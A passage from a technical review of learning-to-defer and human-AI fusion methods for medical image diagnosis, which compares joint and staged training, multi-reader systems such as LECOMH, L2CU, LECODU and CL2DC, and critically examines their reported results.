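| CAMELYON16 | One layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | One layer | −1.3% | 5.1% | 15.2% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 50 hidden units | −0.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

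A one-layer network has no hidden units, so it can only compute a weighted sum of its input features. The 73% improvement is over a very weak model, and a second layer removes most of the advantage. On CAMELYON16, the simpler, deferral-like version gained up to 20% with one layer. With two layers, it gained up to 15% with 20 hidden units and nothing with 50. On Galaxy Zoo, however, the simpler version gained more with two layers (29%) than with one (10% to 15%).

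All the differences on Galaxy Zoo were statistically significant, as were those for the simpler version on CAMELYON16. Many of the value-of-information differences on CAMELYON16 were not significant, and the largest ones in the plots only reached $p<0.15$. The comparison may also favour joint training a little, because at each query cost the researchers reported the best of several jointly trained versions. This is fair only if they chose it on data other than the test cases.

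Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell on just 10% of the slides, and two features of the suspicious areas were enough to identify those slides. On them, the fixed model had an error rate of 0.29 and the jointly trained model made no errors. This is a difference of roughly four slides, since 10% of 127 is about 13. The jointly trained model made more errors than the fixed model on a group of slides that the pathologists read almost perfectly. The loss is designed to make this trade, but total loss fell by only 2%.

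The Galaxy Zoo results show the same tradeoff on a larger dataset. On one class of galaxy, the jointly trained model had a higher error rate than the fixed model when it worked alone, but a lower one when it could ask people. It asked slightly more often than the fixed model, but not often enough to explain the whole improvement.

### Limited models and unequal errors

Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training helps most when the model has limited capacity and when some errors are more serious than others. In both cases, training has to prioritize which errors to avoid. If all three networks in the value-of-information version matched the true probabilities, fixed training would give the best possible decisions. The seriousness of each error would then matter only at the end, when the system picks the answer with the highest expected utility.

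Charusaie and colleagues turned the point about capacity into a theorem for deferral with two classes. They call fixed training "staged". They measure a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible labelling. Let $d_m$ be this number for the classifier and $d_r$ for the rejector, and let $\Delta$ be the gap in error rate between staged and joint training for the least favourable data and human. They prove that, for the best-chosen families of those sizes,

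$$\frac{1}{d_m+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_m}$$

A linear classifier with nine features has $d_m=10$, so staged training is at least 9 percentage points worse for some combination of data and human. With $d_m=1{,}000$ and $d_r=10$, the gap is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Modern networks have a far larger $d_m$, so the lower bound is close to zero. The upper bound holds for the most favourable families of a given size and might not hold for the network a hospital actually uses. Both bounds also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

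When data are limited, staged training also has an advantage, because it can train the classifier on every image that has a reference label and needs human readings only for the rejector. Joint training can use only images that have both a reference label and a human reading. Charusaie and colleagues tested both predictions on small everyday photographs, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. Joint training's lead shrank as the classifier grew, and staged training did better when most images had no human label. Pretraining the joint system on all the images helped, but it still did worse than staged training when human labels were scarce. They usually are scarce in hospitals, which have large archives of diagnosed images but few independent second readings.

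Newer results mostly agree. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* trains a classifier and estimates of each expert's accuracy. When these were separate networks, training them together rather than one after the other changed accuracy on small pictures of clothing by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is expected, because the loss then splits into two independent parts and the classifier never specialises. Letting them share a network raised accuracy from roughly 95.5% to 95.9%. An earlier two-stage method reached only 90% to 91% in the same test, so the choice of loss made far more difference than the order of training.

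The training-free rule in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* was about as accurate as trained deferral systems, with up to 91.3% fewer expert-labelled examples. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives an ideal rule for a classifier that can't be changed. The rule is much the same as the one for joint training, with a threshold that limits how often the system defers.

Medical systems often have to leave the model unchanged. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, point out that medical models can be large or proprietary, so changing their parameters is expensive or forbidden. They kept the model fixed and trained only a rejector, using radiologists' recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays. The plain deferral system was right on 92.0% of the findings, the same as the model alone, while the radiologists were right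 on 91.9%. It beat both the model and the radiologists on two larger datasets, but the model's predictions there were simulated. Sun and colleagues suspect that their rejector overfitted the 324 images. They didn't test training the model and rejector together, which would have meant fitting even more parameters to the same data.

Joint training could still help when a hospital freezes a large pretrained network and trains only a small final layer, because the trainable part then has limited capacity, but the evidence is mixed. Mozannar and colleagues favour such linear layers because cases with both a human reading and a reference label are expensive to collect. On synthetic data that no linear pair could fit perfectly, their loss gave an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 7.5% for the best possible pair. In the CAMELYON16 experiment, which similarly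 placed a small network on top of a large one, 50 hidden units were enough to remove nearly all of the benefit. In the 2026 comparison of surrogate losses, linear layers on a frozen network did best with the loss that doesn't specialise the classifier, reaching 96.2% accuracy on photographs with real human labels. The joint losses that link the two tasks mostly reached 95% to 96%.

Fixed training therefore looks like the better default for a hospital with a capable pretrained model. However, the recent comparisons all concern deferral, so they are only indirect evidence about the version with three networks.

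### A weaker model, tied to its readers

A specialised model is less accurate alone, sometimes by much more than the specialisation requires. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* tests classifiers trained jointly with several older deferral losses, using photographs and 8 to 32 synthetic experts who largely duplicated one another. A classifier trained alone was about 91% accurate, but with one of the older losses its accuracy fell to 83% with 8 experts and 68% with 32. Even with the experts' help, every system trained with an older loss did worse than the classifier trained alone. A clinic with one reader per case is a much easier setting, but the result shows that a joint loss can damage the classifier without helping the team.

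Mozannar and colleagues partly fix this by adding an ordinary classification loss on all cases to the team loss, with a weight chosen on validation data. The classifier then still learns something from the cases that go to the human, but their guarantee of finding an error-free pair when one exists no longer holds for the combined loss.

Training a model around a human's mistakes becomes a weakness when that human is unavailable. Leitão and colleagues give the example of fraud analysts who are temporarily absent, so the model has to decide the cases its training neglected. A pathology department whose specialist is on leave would face the same problem, and a fixed model would perform better there.

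Doctors may also ignore a specialised model's advice when they need it most. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* assumes that people follow their own judgement when they are confident and, when they are unsure, accept the model's advice with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them on the confident cases. If a specialised model agrees with a doctor on only 60% of the confident cases, the doctor would take its advice only 60% of the time on the unsure ones, where it is most useful. The experiments simulate this behaviour from recorded accuracy and confidence, so they don't show how doctors would react in practice. The problem doesn't arise if software combines the clinician's and model's predictions, but it would if the hospital also showed the model's output to its clinicians.

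Joint training also fits the model to the mistakes of particular people. If a new pathologist finds different slides hard, the model may be weak on those slides too. Adapting to a new pathologist therefore means retraining the classifier as well as the query rule.

Even the same readers perform differently over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, that is about 283 false alarms instead of 173. A model trained around the early-morning mistakes would no longer fit the mistakes readers make by noon. Mou and colleagues give the rejector a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, while the classifier's task stays the same throughout the day. In their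 simulations, this improved on ordinary deferral. In a clinic, it would require learning soon after each reading whether it was correct, but a biopsy result can take days.

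## Working with several clinicians, and with clinicians new to the system

In most hospitals, several pathologists with different habits share the slides, and the one on duty may be new. A confusion matrix or jointly trained model that suits one pathologist may not suit another. Ramgolam and colleagues note that deferral systems trained on a fixed group of experts generalise poorly to new people. A system for several clinicians therefore has to choose whom to consult and estimate how reliable they are, even when it has little data on them.

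### Dividing the cases among a team

Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, extend joint training to several people. An allocation network looks at the image and gives each team member a weight, with $w_0(x)$ for the classifier and $w_j(x)$ for person $j$. The weights add up to 1. During training, the team's probability for class $y$ is

$$P_{\text{team}}(y\mid x)=w_0(x)\,p_y(x)+\sum_j w_j(x)\,\mathbb{1}[h_j=y]$$

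and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the true class. This is essentially the mixed loss of Wilder and colleagues, with more people and no charge for asking.

Suppose an X-ray shows an opacity. The classifier gives it a probability of 60%, radiologist A reports it and radiologist B misses it. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the team's probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62. Training can raise this probability by moving weight from B to A on similar images, or by improving the classifier on those images. Once the system is in use, it defers the whole decision to the member with the largest weight.

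The medical test used the NIH chest X-rays, where each image had readings from three of 22 radiologists. The method needs everyone's reading of every training image. Hemmer and colleagues found four pairs of radiologists with more than 800 images in common, but could not add a third radiologist to any pair because the overlap was too small. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Pair | Classifier trained alone | Better radiologist | Both radiologists, no classifier | Radiologists and classifier |
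|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.13 | 95.34 | 95.34 | 95.45 |
| 2 | 84.70 | 91.01 | 91.08 | 91.72 |
| 3 | 84.59 | 88.84 | 88.33 | 90.36 |
| 4 | 83.63 | 91.31 | 91.29 | 91.51 |

In every pair, the team was more accurate than its better radiologist alone, but by only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain was largest in the pair whose better radiologist was least accurate. In the first pair, the better radiologist would have done nearly as well on the cases the system gave to others. On the cases given to the classifier, the radiologist would have been 96.4% accurate, compared with the classifier's 97.7%. On those given to the other radiologist, the figure would have been 98.6%, compared with the colleague's 98.8%.

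The classifier's own predictions were right on only 31.9% of the cases it passed to that colleague, which is worse than chance for a yes-or-no finding. It had specialised so much that it could not replace an absent radiologist. Hemmer and colleagues leave open what to do when the most suitable person is unavailable, and they do not limit how many cases one person may receive.

### Choosing how many readers to ask

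*Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes LECOMH, a system that fuses the readings instead. Its classifier is pre-trained with a method that tolerates wrong labels, and CROWDLAB builds consensus labels for the rest of the training. For each image, a selection module then chooses whether to use the model alone or with one, two or three readers. A two-layer fusion network receives the model's probabilities and the chosen readers' labels, with zeros in place of readers who were not selected.

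If $g_j(x)$ is the selection module's probability for asking $j$ readers, $\bar y$ is the consensus label and $\tilde y$ is the fused prediction, the loss on one image is

$$\ell(\bar y,\tilde y)+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{3} j\,g_j(x)$$

The sum is the expected number of human labels, so $\lambda$ is the penalty per label. For example, probabilities of 0.48, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.45 give an expected number of 1.45. Training replaces the choice of an option with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax.

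The results below are accuracies in per cent. The two fused systems have a reported coverage of 50%, so the model presumably decides half the cases alone.

| Task | Model alone | Average reader | Fused, one reader | Fused, up to three readers | Majority vote of three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang | 82.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NIH, airspace opacity | 86.7 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
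| NIH, nodule or mass | 87.4 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 94.1 |

On Chaoyang, fusing the model with one pathologist added only half a percentage point to the average pathologist's accuracy. Nearly all of the gain came from asking more pathologists, and a plain vote of all three, without the model, did just as well. Because that vote matches the reference labels on all but about six of the 1,435 test patches, a system can score highly just by reproducing the vote.

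The NIH results are better evidence for fusion, because one reader and the model together score three to five points higher than either alone. Zhang and colleagues say that the reference labels for NIH are also a majority vote, but the vote would then score 100%, so they probably used the panel's labels.

If LECOMH matches the vote with fewer readings, it is still useful. But it probably used more human labels than its reported coverage of 50% implies, because that coverage is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. The model alone gets about 250 of the Chaoyang test patches wrong, so the selection module would have to spot all but a handful of them from the image. The published examples suggest that it can't. In three of the six for Chaoyang, the model was wrong and "model alone" was still the most probable option, at 45% to 49%, yet the final answer agreed with the pathologists. Zhang and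 colleagues also describe drawing the option at random from these probabilities, which could have brought the pathologists in. But if those examples are typical, random draws would still select "model alone" for nearly half of the model's mistakes, and about 8% of all patches would be wrong.

LECOMH also picks its readers at random, and its fusion network gets no information about which reader gave each label. Zhang and colleagues call this its major limitation, because it assumes that readers perform about equally well. Accuracy differs among the pathologists on Chaoyang, and a single request reaches the one with 99% accuracy only a third of the time.

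The 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues instead chooses a particular reader to consult. It was tested on everyday photographs with synthetic experts, each reliable on about a third of the groups of classes. Accuracy rose clearly when a third expert covered the groups that the first two had missed, then levelled off, even with as many as 50 experts. A department may therefore gain more from one colleague with a different specialty than from several whose specialty it already covers. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) selects a subset of people for each case. In simulations with recorded labels of photographs, its greedy algorithm found subsets close to the best possible.

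### Matching a new reader to a profile

None of these systems helps much with a pathologist who joined after the system was trained. L2CU, by Pitawela and colleagues, assumes that a newcomer will make much the same kinds of errors as some group of earlier readers.

It finds those groups by taking 20 labels per class from each earlier reader and putting each reader's labels in a row, ordered by class. Fuzzy k-means clustering groups similar rows, and each group becomes a profile. The silhouette score determines the number of profiles, and is close to 1 when the groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap.

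For each profile $k$, L2CU then estimates a label-transition matrix $T_k$, a confusion matrix pooled over the readers in the profile. If five readers each label 20 adenomas and 15 of the 100 labels are "serrated lesion", the entry for that mistake is 0.15. Pooling makes the matrix less noisy than one based on a single reader's 20 adenomas, but it hides any differences between readers in the group.

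Dividing the readers into profiles leaves few labels per profile, so L2CU generates more. For every training image in a profile's set, it draws new labels from the matrix row for the image's consensus class. It would label our adenomas "serrated lesion" in about 15% of draws. On CIFAR-10N, a set of everyday photographs labelled by 747 people, accuracy was 61.5% without generated labels, 98.0% with one per image and 98.9% with five. The generated labels, like those of the simulated test readers, don't depend on how hard each image is.

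L2CU trains one fusion network per profile. A base model turns the image into a score for each class, a small network does the same for the reader's label, and a third network computes the joint prediction $m_k(x,h)$ from both sets of scores. With $\hat h$ as a generated label, the loss is

$$\ell\big(\bar y,\,m_k(x,\hat h)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(\hat h,\,T_k^{\top}m_k(x,\hat h)\big)$$

The first term pushes the joint prediction towards the consensus label. The second multiplies the predicted true class by $T_k^{\top}$ to predict what this kind of reader would write, then compares that prediction with the label. The best results came with $\lambda=0.1$, so the second term has much less weight than the first.

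A newcomer then takes a short test on images with known answers, 80 of them for Chaoyang. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that works well on small datasets, compares the newcomer's row of labels with earlier rows and picks a profile. Using only the best-matching profile's network worked better than averaging the networks, weighted by how well their profiles matched (98.8% against 94.5% on Chaoyang). Finally, L2CU admits only newcomers who score lower on the test than the base model.

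### Who gets in, and how much they gain

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the admitted readers.

| Dataset | Readers admitted | Reader alone | Joint, with profiles | Joint, without profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 80 of 80 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,022 of 2,571 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H (clothing) | 182 of 183 | 66.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| Chaoyang | 2 of 3 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 |

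Every admitted reader improved, but the readers are simulated and their errors depend only on the true class, which favours fusion. The table also omits the model's own accuracy. In a separate breakdown of outcomes, which doesn't quite match these figures, the Chaoyang base model is 96.0% accurate and the joint prediction 97.5%. Most of the rise from 85.8% therefore seems to come from having a good model.

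Chaoyang can't show how L2CU handles a new pathologist either. It has only three pathologists, L2CU found three profiles, and the simulated test readers came from the same three people. The silhouette score of 0.99 reflects the fact that each profile is in effect one person. The photograph and clothing datasets do use different readers for training and testing, but those readers are members of the public.

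On those sets the silhouette scores are between 0.01 and 0.09, so the profiles barely differ. Pitawela and colleagues attribute this to the large number of people with subtly different habits. L2CU's method of comparing readers may also contribute. Suppose two readers each call a quarter of adenomas "serrated lesion". Each reader's row of 20 adenoma labels comes from different random images, so the two rows differ in 7.5 places on average, while each differs from a perfect reader's row in only five. Comparing how often each reader makes each mistake would avoid this problem.

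It is therefore surprising that two overlapping profiles reportedly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10N from 91.8% to 98.9%. The experiment without profiles also has an impossible result on CIFAR-10H, where accuracy supposedly fell from 94.0% to 91.1% although the system changed only 0.6% of the correct labels to wrong ones. Profiles may well help, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much. Assigning readers to the wrong profile lowered accuracy to 92% on CIFAR-10N and 89% on Chaoyang, so a hospital that uses profiles needs a reliable test for matching readers to them.

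The admission rule exists because L2CU made one pathologist worse, whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3%, or roughly six more errors on 2,059 patches. Pitawela and colleagues cite the theory of Steyvers and colleagues for the idea that the model has to outperform the person. But under that theory, a weaker model can also help, as one did in the experiments by Kerrigan and colleagues. An ideal rule for combining their predictions could at worst repeat the clinician's label, so the loss on Chaoyang suggests imperfect training. The admission rule probably turns away some good clinicians who would have benefited.

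It also depends on a small test of 80 images. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time can easily score anywhere from 83% to 97% on a test of that size. If the base model is 92% accurate, whether the system admits this pathologist will depend on luck.

### Learning about a reader during use

A hospital can test newcomers without using the profiles. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses a small assessment set for each expert to decide who is most suitable for an ambiguous case. Adding a colleague requires an assessment before they start, but no retraining. The paper leaves the case of a completely unknown expert to future work.

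*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns about experts while it is in use. The method predicts numbers, such as temperatures, so it does not apply directly to diagnosis. If $h$ is the expert's forecast and $m$ the model's, the final prediction is $h+\Delta(h-m)$, where the correction $\Delta$ depends on the difference between the two forecasts. An expert whose forecasts are always two degrees too high is well worth consulting once the system has learned to subtract two degrees.

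When an expert is new, the system gives equal weight to two corrections of their answers, one learned from all experts and one learned from that expert alone. It then shifts weight to whichever has worked better for that expert, and it keeps the personal correction if the expert leaves and returns. Early on, a poor correction can make a useful expert seem not worth the fee. If the system stopped consulting that expert, it would have no new answers to reveal the mistake, so the method favours experts whose corrected forecasts might still prove good. On four streams of data, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that use the expert's answer unchanged.

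Montreuil and colleagues assume that the true outcome becomes known after every prediction. In pathology, that outcome is often unavailable or arrives months later. Where reference diagnoses are available, a hospital could do something similar with a confusion matrix by treating the profile as a set of imaginary readings. For example, a profile with a 15% error rate could count as three mistakes on 20 adenomas. If the newcomer then reads 20 real adenomas without making that mistake, the estimate drops to three in 40, or 7.5%. The newcomer's own habits gradually replace the group's in the estimate, so the initial choice of profile isn't permanent.

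### When both the reader and the model are wrong

In the results of Pitawela and colleagues, both parties were wrong in 0.89% of the Chaoyang cases. The joint prediction was still right in 0.13% of all cases, so the system corrected about 15% of their shared mistakes. Chaoyang has four classes, so picking at random among those that neither party named would correct at least a third. On Fashion-MNIST-H, the system corrected about two thirds of the shared mistakes, or 4.29% of all cases, which would be impressive with ten classes. But the readers are right on 89% of the pictures in the breakdown behind that figure and on 66% in the accuracy results, so the figure is hard to interpret.

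They also offer an argument for why such recoveries are possible. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the events that the model, the reader and the joint prediction are right. Assuming that $A$ and $B$ are independent, both overall and among the cases where $C$ holds, they derive

$$P(C\mid \neg A,\neg B)=\frac{\big(1-P(A\mid C)\big)\big(1-P(B\mid C)\big)P(C)}{\big(1-P(A)\big)\big(1-P(B)\big)}$$

This is above zero as long as each probability on the right is strictly between 0 and 1.

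The algebra is correct, but the second independence assumption already contains the conclusion. It implies that if each party is sometimes wrong when the joint answer is right, then both must sometimes be wrong together when the joint answer is right. The assumption fails for a deferral system, which can never be right when both parties are wrong. Each party can still be wrong in some of the cases the system gets right, so the formula would wrongly predict that the system is sometimes right when both are wrong. Nothing in the argument shows that the assumption holds for L2CU.

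The first assumption does not hold on their own data. If errors on Chaoyang were independent, the model and the reader would both be wrong in about 0.19% of cases. The observed rate is 0.89%, nearly five times as high.

The more likely explanation is the one from the skin-lesion example, where the reader's wrong label shifted the prediction to the model's second choice. The fusion network might also be better at classifying images than the base model, because its training continues to adjust the base model's parameters. In that case, the reader's label would not have contributed to the recovery. Replacing the labels in these cases with random ones would show how many of the recoveries depend on the reader.

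## Choosing case by case between the model, the clinician and both

Fusion without a gating model requires a clinician to read every case, and when the model is already right, most of those readings don't change the result. Recent systems therefore choose, for each case, whether to accept the model's answer, accept the clinician's label, or fuse the two.

### When a reading is worth its cost

Suppose a pathology department receives three kinds of slide, with these invented accuracies in per cent:

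| Kind of slide | Share of slides | Model alone | Pathologist alone | Fitted joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Borderline | 25 | 80 | 85 | 93 |
| Unfamiliar to the model | 15 | 50 | 90 | 88 |

Combining the model's prediction with the pathologist's on every slide gives an accuracy of 95.25%, but pathologists have to read every slide. If the model decides the clear slides alone, they read 60% fewer slides and accuracy drops only to 94.65%. Also accepting the pathologist's label unchanged on slides unfamiliar to the model raises accuracy to 94.95%. A pure deferral system with the same number of readings is less accurate, at 92.95%, because it can't use the model's evidence on the borderline slides.

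An ideal joint prediction is at least as accurate as the clinician's label and needs the same reading by the clinician. In theory, a system therefore needs only the model alone and the joint prediction. But the fitted joint prediction in the table does worse than the pathologist on unfamiliar slides, as might happen if the fusion network had seen few of them in training. In a mixed system, deferring to the clinician protects against poor fusion but doesn't save any readings compared with fusion.

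Charusaie, Jafari Fesharaki and Samadi (2024, *Defer-and-Fusion*) derived the best possible predictor for a system that can both defer to a human and use the human's decision in its final answer. They report a strict improvement over deferral, both in theory and in experiments. The improvement can't be strict for every problem, because ideal fusion usually only matches ideal deferral when there are two classes and the human gives just a single label for each case. Their method works with a single expert.

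Pugnana and colleagues worked out which cases should get a reading when the budget allows readings for at most a share $\beta$ of them. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the expected loss of the model alone minus the expected loss of the joint prediction. The best rule is to ask whenever

$$\Delta(x)>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest number, zero or above, that keeps the share of queries within $\beta$. In the pathology example, a hundred readings produce 1 more right answer on clear slides, 13 on borderline slides and 38 on unfamiliar ones. With a budget of 20%, the department should therefore read all the unfamiliar slides and a fifth of the borderline ones. It can set $\tau$ on past cases, so the system can decide about each new slide as it arrives.

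They tested this approach on about 4,400 chest X-rays, where the task was to determine whether a patient had none of four conditions. When the simulated expert gave only a label, "healthy" or "not healthy", fusion did no better than deferral, and both barely beat the expert alone. The two-class argument predicts this. When the expert gave a probability for each of the four conditions, fusion was up to about 5 percentage points more accurate than deferral, with the largest gain at 10% coverage. But each probability was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported that condition, while the label was drawn at random using the same shares. Part of the gain therefore probably came from pooling several physicians' readings.

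The order of training mattered too. One version trained the fusion model first, then the standard model and the query rule around it. The rule chose the fusion model so often that the standard model learned too little to work alone. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per query during training raised accuracy on the X-rays by about 16 points at 90% coverage. A version that trained all three together did not need the penalty.

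### LECODU: how many readers to ask

LECODU extends the choice to several readers. Its selection module uses the image to assign a probability to each of $2M+1$ options, where $M$ is the number of readers available. With three readers there are seven options: the model alone; the model with one, two or three readers; and one, two or three readers without the model. A small fusion network then combines the chosen predictions. LECOMH also uses such a network, but all its options include the model.

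Let $g^{C}_j(x)$ be the probability of combining the model with $j$ readers and $g^{D}_j(x)$ the probability of deferring to $j$ readers. With $\bar y$ as the consensus label and $\tilde y$ as the final prediction, the loss on one image is

$$\ell(\bar y,\tilde y)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M} j\,\big(g^{C}_j(x)+g^{D}_j(x)\big)$$

Every human label costs one unit, whether or not the model also takes part.

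The Gumbel-softmax, which LECOMH also uses, replaces the choice of an option with a set of smooth weights. It adds a random number $n_j$ to the logarithm of each option's probability $g_j$ and computes

$$z_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log g_j+n_j)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log g_k+n_k)/T\big)}$$

The random numbers come from a distribution chosen so that option $j$ has the largest total with probability exactly $g_j$. The weights therefore behave like a random draw, but a small change in $g_j$ changes them only slightly. The temperature $T$ determines how close they come to selecting a single option. Without the random numbers, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become weights of about 99.8%, 0.2% and 0% at $T=0.2$. At $T=5$, the value in LECODU's selection module, they become roughly 41%, 32% and 28%, so every option contributes to the prediction during training.

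Zhang and colleagues tested LECODU on Chaoyang, where the model alone was 82.4% accurate and the pathologists 86% to 99%. They also used photographs with synthetic readers who were wrong half the time. The model alone was 95.9% accurate on those. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "deferral" is the best of several single-reader methods at each cost:

| Reported labels per image | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
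|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, LECODU | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Chaoyang, deferral | 87.8 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Photographs with poor readers, LECODU | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Photographs with poor readers, deferral | 92.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 50.0 |

Zhang and colleagues say that LECODU performs best with a moderate number of labels, between 0.2 and 0.4 per image. In their Chaoyang results, however, its accuracy rises until 0.6 and then levels off. Deferral does peak between 0.2 and 0.4, because at one label per image every case goes to a reader and the system is only as accurate as the readers. With poor readers, each additional deferral lowers accuracy. LECODU avoids that loss, but it gains only about 0.2 points over the model alone.

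The Chaoyang result at 0.2 labels per image looks suspiciously good. That rate allows 287 labels for 1,435 test patches. The model alone gets about 252 patches wrong and LECODU only about 27, so the selection module would have to find nearly all of the model's mistakes from the image alone and use few labels on other patches.

The five published examples, from a set of everyday photographs, suggest a possible explanation. In all five, "model alone" has a probability of at least 90%. In two of them the model is wrong, yet the final answer is right and agrees with most of the human labels, which the fusion network should not have received. The probabilities imply an average of 0.20 labels per picture, which matches the reported cost, so that cost seems to be an expected number of labels. If the smooth weights stay in place during testing, the fusion network receives some human information for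 every picture, and the true number of readings is much higher.

Like LECOMH, LECODU picks readers at random, as if they were interchangeable. This keeps the number of options small and avoids having to identify anyone, but Zhang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. They also warn that the system could make people rely too much on AI and lose some of their decision-making skill. A gate might add to this problem in a hospital, since pathologists would get less practice on the slides it doesn't send them.

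### CL2DC: a named reader and a coverage target

The 2026 system CL2DC (coverage-constrained learning to defer and complement) does not assume that readers are interchangeable. Its gating model also chooses among $2M+1$ options, but here $j$ identifies a particular person. The options are the model alone and, for each reader $j$, that reader alone or with the model. The fusion module receives the model's probabilities and the reader's label and identity, so it can treat "serrated lesion" from one pathologist differently from the same label from another.

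In the notation used so far, with $h_{ij}$ as reader $j$'s label for image $i$, Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[g_0(x_i)\,\ell\big(\bar y_i,m(x_i)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}g^{D}_j(x_i)\,\ell\big(\bar y_i,h_{ij}\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}g^{C}_j(x_i)\,\ell\big(\bar y_i,m_j(x_i,h_{ij})\big)\Big]$$

$$+\;\kappa_k\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_0(x_i)\Big)\Big]^2$$

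The terms work as follows:

- $g_0(x_i)$ is the gate's probability for the model alone, and it multiplies the loss of the model's own prediction.
- $g^{D}_j(x_i)$ is the probability of accepting reader $j$'s label, and it multiplies the loss of that label.
- $g^{C}_j(x_i)$ is the probability of fusing the model with reader $j$, and it multiplies the loss of their joint prediction $m_j$.
- The last line is a penalty that applies when the average probability of "model alone" is below the target coverage $\varepsilon$. Its weight $\kappa_k$ changes with each training step $k$.

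For example, suppose the consensus label for a slide is "serrated lesion" and there is one reader. The model gives that class a probability of 38%, so its loss is 0.97. The reader's label is right, so its loss is 0. The joint prediction gives the class 80%, so its loss is 0.22. If the gate's probabilities are 0.3 for the model, 0.2 for the reader and 0.5 for the joint prediction, the loss on the slide is 0.40. Training can lower this loss by improving the model's prediction and the joint prediction, or by moving the gate's probability towards the reader.

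A wrong label gives the true class a probability of zero, which would make the loss infinite. Any implementation therefore has to replace the zero with a small number. A probability of 1% makes the loss 4.6, while one in ten million makes it 16.1. A smaller number makes the gate more likely to choose fusion over plain deferral.

Without the coverage penalty, the gate would hardly ever choose the model alone, since the readers are usually more accurate. One could penalize each label instead, as LECODU does, but Zhang and colleagues found that a small change in the per-label penalty often sent coverage to 0% or 100%. This is likely to happen when the expected gain from a reading is similar for most images, because raising the per-label penalty slightly above that gain makes the gate stop requesting readings for nearly all of them. With the coverage penalty, a hospital can specify the coverage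 it wants. If the target is 60% and the average is 45%, the penalty is $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, times its weight. The penalty is zero when the average is above 60%.

The weight follows the rule $\kappa_{k+1}=a(\kappa_k+k)$, starting from 1. After a hundred steps, it reaches 5,051 with $a=1$ but only about 11 with $a=0.1$. On everyday photographs, $a=1$ gave clearly lower accuracy at low coverage, and smaller values of $a$ gave higher accuracy at nearly every coverage level.

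The penalty applies to average probabilities, while the running system takes the most probable option. In one example from Galaxy Zoo, the gate gives 40% to the model alone and 59% to fusion with an expert. The system consults the expert, but the picture counts as 0.40 toward the average for the model alone. A gate that produced these numbers for every picture would meet a 40% target without ever letting the model decide alone. The average probabilities did match the coverage levels on the Galaxy Zoo test set, but a hospital should count how often the model actually decides alone.

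The next table, from Zhang and colleagues' preprint of the same work, compares CL2DC with other systems on recorded human readings. It gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the average accuracy as coverage goes from 0% to 100%.

| System | Chaoyang, three readers | NIH, airspace opacity | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral, random reader | 82.49 | 88.63 | 80.34 |
| Defer-and-fusion, random reader | 84.07 | 88.26 | 81.19 |
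| LECODU, random readers | 85.71 | 88.19 | 82.47 |
| Deferral, chosen reader | 87.93 | 90.14 | 82.31 |
| CL2DC | 88.91 | 91.53 | 85.27 |

On Chaoyang and NIH, choosing the right reader helped more than fusing the model's prediction with a random reader's. This makes sense on Chaoyang, where one pathologist matches the reference on 99% of images. Defer-and-fusion improved on deferral on Chaoyang, which has four classes, but not on NIH, which has two. CL2DC did beat deferral to a chosen reader on NIH, but the gain probably comes from better training, since ideal fusion would offer little or no advantage there.

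LECODU's area on Chaoyang also casts doubt on its earlier results. If each label covered one patch, those results would imply an area of about 98, but the later experiment gave 85.71. The experiments differ because the later one adds the coverage penalty to every system, but the gap is very large.

### Taking away deferral or fusion

The most direct comparison of deferral and fusion comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed one of them from CL2DC and kept the rest. At any given coverage, both reduced versions need one reading for each remaining case, so neither has an advantage in human effort. These are the areas under the accuracy-coverage curve:

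| Options available | Galaxy Zoo | MiceBone |
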